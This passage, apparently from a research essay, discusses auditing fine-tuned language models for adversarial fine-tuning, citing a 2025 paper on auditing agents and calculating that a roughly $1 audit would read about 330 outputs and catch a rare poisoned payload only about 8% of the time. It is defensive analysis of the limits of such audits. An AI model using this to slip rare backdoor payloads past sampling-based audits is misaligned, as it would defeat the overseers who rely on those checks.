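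A very cheap audit may read too few outputs to find rare payloads. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a language model with access to the training data could audit a fine-tuned model for about $1, less than 1% of the average fine-tuning cost of $120. The auditor could also question the finished model, which may reveal some problems without finding the examples that caused them. But at the list price of Claude Sonnet 4, the model used as the auditor, $1 pays for reading at most about 330 outputs of 1,000 tokens. In the running example, a sample of that size would have about an 8% chance of including a payload (own calculations).
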